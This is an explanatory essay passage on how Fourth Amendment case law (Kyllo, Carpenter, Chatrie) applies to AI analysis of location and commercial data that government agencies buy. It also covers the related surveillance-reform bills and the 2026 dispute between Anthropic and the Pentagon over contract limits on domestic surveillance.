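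In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court reached the same result on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed by attaching the device. But five justices, in two separate opinions, accepted that long-term tracking can violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority applied this view to phone company records of which cell towers a phone had used, and held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search.

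The mosaic argument resembles the earlier calculation in which several weak clues produced a strong estimate, and it has no natural threshold for when combined surveillance becomes a search. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected in 2012 that courts would have to decide how long surveillance must last and which methods to add together. In *Carpenter*, the Court left open whether fewer than seven days would also count as a search.

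### Whether an inference can be a search

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) came closest to deciding whether reasoning from data can itself be a search. A federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana and had Kyllo's house scanned from the street with a thermal imager. The garage roof and one wall were unusually warm, so the agent concluded that Kyllo was using heat lamps.

Five justices held that the scan was a search. The four dissenters argued that the device had only measured heat leaving the house, and that working out what was happening there was an inference, not a search. Justice Antonin Scalia answered for the majority that officials can't excuse an intrusive measurement by saying they still had to interpret it. But he added in a footnote that if the dissenters meant only that an inference alone is not a search, the majority agreed.

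The justices therefore disagreed about the measurement, not the inference. If the police lawfully hold a woman's receipts and use a model to infer whether she is pregnant, *Kyllo* does not protect her.

Courts still consider what data can reveal when they decide whether obtaining the data was a search. The phone records in *Carpenter* placed the defendant only within an area of up to four square miles, so investigators had to deduce his movements, and the Court held that the need for deduction didn't make the records harmless. Better models could bring more kinds of records under the Fourth Amendment. However, the rule in *Kyllo* covers devices that are "not in general public use", and more than a billion people now use AI, so the government could argue that its analysts have only done what anyone with a chatbot can do.

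### Two hours of location data

The latest major case is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time. Google gave them records without names for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union. The officers chose nine of them, received two hours of their movements, and then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

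On June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that two hours of location data was too little to reveal much, since one stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why someone went there. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. More fundamentally, the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much the police learn. Officials who can pick any two hours from a database of everyone's movements have great power over people.

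For phone location data, this reasoning makes the mosaic argument largely unnecessary. A court no longer has to ask how many records the police obtained or what they could infer from them, so the protection doesn't depend on how good the police's software is.

The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and Chatrie may still lose, because courts often admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith. For Google's users, the ruling may matter less than the company's earlier move of these location records from its own servers to their devices. Google made that change in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

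The ruling also leaves unclear which other data it protects. Since the 1970s, the Court has held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He thought the old rule still covers all of these.

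Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision more broadly. They think protection now depends on whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the person shared them so that the company itself could use them. Even on this reading, shopping records are poorly protected, because a customer expects a store to know what it sold her. Card payments also show where she was and when, so the police might use them as a proxy for location data that requires a warrant.

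### What agencies buy

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned data that the government had ordered a company to hand over. Agencies can also buy location data from brokers, who get much of it from phone apps and advertising. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service and the Internal Revenue Service among the other buyers. It also cites the main legal argument for the practice, that the Fourth Amendment doesn't regulate purchases on the open market.

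The most detailed official account is ODNI (2022), a report by a panel of outside advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies and offices. A partly declassified version became public in June 2023. The report covers only data that anyone, including foreign governments, can buy. Under the agencies' rules, such data count as "publicly available information", the same category as a newspaper, and face fewer restrictions than other intelligence.

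The advisers considered this category outdated. Police generally need a warrant to get one person's location history from a phone company, but the same kind of information about millions of Americans is openly for sale. Even when sellers remove names, a buyer can often restore them with other purchased data. Such data now cover nearly everyone in detail that agencies could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person. CBS News (2023) quotes the report's warning that even with proper controls, these data could increase the government's power to levels that "may exceed our constitutional traditions".

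The panel's first recommendation was that the agencies find out what data they were buying. Earlier attempts to do this from purchasing records had failed. EPIC, the privacy group whose request led to the report's release, adds in *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023) that the agencies had no common position on what *Carpenter* meant for purchases.

In May 2024 the director's office published a common framework. In the accompanying statement (ODNI 2024), the office acknowledges that data people don't consider especially sensitive can threaten privacy when agencies combine and analyze them with better tools. This is close to the mosaic argument, but the framework is an internal policy. According to ODNI's *Commercially Available Information*, it sets a baseline and lets each agency adapt its approach to suit its mission.

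Some agencies already use AI for this kind of analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reports that the Department of Homeland Security has spent millions of dollars on AI tools for immigration enforcement. The tools combine social media monitoring with visa records to produce automated threat assessments of foreigners. The group also says brokers sell agencies finished profiles and models as well as raw data.

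### Whether paying changes the law

*End-Running Warrants*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, quotes the government's position that *Carpenter* does not require a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence. *Surveillance for Sale*, in Criminal Legal News, notes that courts still have not directly decided the question after *Chatrie*.

The government's argument has some force, because a broker who sells data willingly hasn't been ordered to hand it over, and it would be odd if an advertiser or a foreign spy could buy a file that the FBI could not. But the willingness that matters is arguably the phone user's, not the broker's. The majority in *Chatrie* wrote that people don't give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that it makes little sense for this protection to disappear because the government paid for the data.

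They still don't expect courts to settle the issue soon. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, argues that its purchases raise no constitutional problem because the data contain advertising numbers instead of phone numbers. This argument is weak if the agency can identify people from the places they visit. But agencies rarely disclose a purchase, so the people affected don't know there is anything to challenge. Chatrie did know about the search in his case, and he was still in court seven years after it.

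### Bills to stop the purchases

The main proposal in Congress is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's approval to obtain. The House passed it in 2024, and the Senate voted on the same reform as an amendment to another law, according to a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups (Demand Progress, 2026). The bill did not become law.

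In 2026 the proposal returned in a larger bill, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. The bill would also change Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The agencies inevitably also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and can then search the database for an American's name. The bill would require a warrant to access Americans' data, except in emergencies. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* reports that a similar requirement failed in the House in 2024 on a vote of 212 to 212.

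Supporters hoped to use the expiry of Section 702 to pass both reforms. The House failed to pass a short extension on June 11, 2026, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the authority expired the next day. The lapse created less pressure than they might have expected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) explains that surveillance the intelligence court has already authorized can continue until March 2027. Neither reform appears to have become law since.

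### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned the same gap in the law. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the US military, including for classified work. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

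In a statement on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but he objected that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

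The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He said the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The two sides seem to have meant different things by surveillance. Wiretapping Americans in bulk would be illegal, but no court has ruled that buying and analyzing their data is. A contract for all lawful purposes would therefore have permitted what Amodei described.

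The government refused the restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label is meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Both cases concerned the designations, so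 neither settled whether agencies may use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans.

The Pentagon reasonably objects to suppliers setting such limits, because voters can replace a government but not a company's management, and a company can drop its principles as easily as it adopted them. The objection is weaker where Congress has set no rule, because the agency then sets its own limits.

### Three possible remedies

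Congress could bar the purchase of data or require a warrant to search or analyze them. An AI company could restrict the use of its model by contract.

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it misses | If the agency changes supplier or runs its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on purchases | New commercial data reaching the agency | Data it already holds, public posts, other government records | Still applies |
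| Warrant to search or analyze | Profiling people without individual suspicion | Analysis that the law doesn't define as a search | Still applies |
| Supplier's contract | Forbidden uses of that company's model | The same analysis with another model | No longer applies |

A ban on purchases limits what even a very good model can infer. But an agency could still use public posts, and Lermen and colleagues showed that these can be enough to identify the writer. The ban would need to cover a broker's conclusions as well as its records. Otherwise, a broker could keep the location data and sell the agency a list of people who probably attended a protest.

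A warrant requirement could cover data from any source, including data bought before a ban. It would be especially effective against mass profiling, because an agency can't show probable cause for everyone in a database. The Defense Intelligence Agency offers a small precedent for restricting searches of data an agency already holds, though it used an internal rule rather than a warrant requirement. It told Senator Wyden in 2021 that it kept purchased location data from inside the United States in a separate database, which staff needed special permission to search. Staff had received that permission five times in two and a half years.

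A search is hard to define. An officer who types in a name is clearly searching, but an AI agent could read every new record and report people whose behavior looks unusual, without anyone entering a name. A law written for name searches would not cover this. Judges would also depend on the agency's own logs to learn what its software had done.

A supplier's limits can take effect without Congress, but they are easy to avoid. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. In March OpenAI said it had added a clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using purchased personal data. On paper, this is close to one of the assurances Anthropic wanted. But the clause applies only to the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's services, and the word "intentionally" leaves room for dispute.

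Suppliers also have trouble enforcing such terms on classified networks. Anthropic told the California court that it could not shut off or alter Claude once the model was running in the military's systems. If so, the company can do little to stop a forbidden use. A supplier that could intervene would be better able to enforce its terms, but the appeals court accepted that kind of influence as a security risk. An agency can avoid the supplier's control by downloading a model and running it on its own computers.
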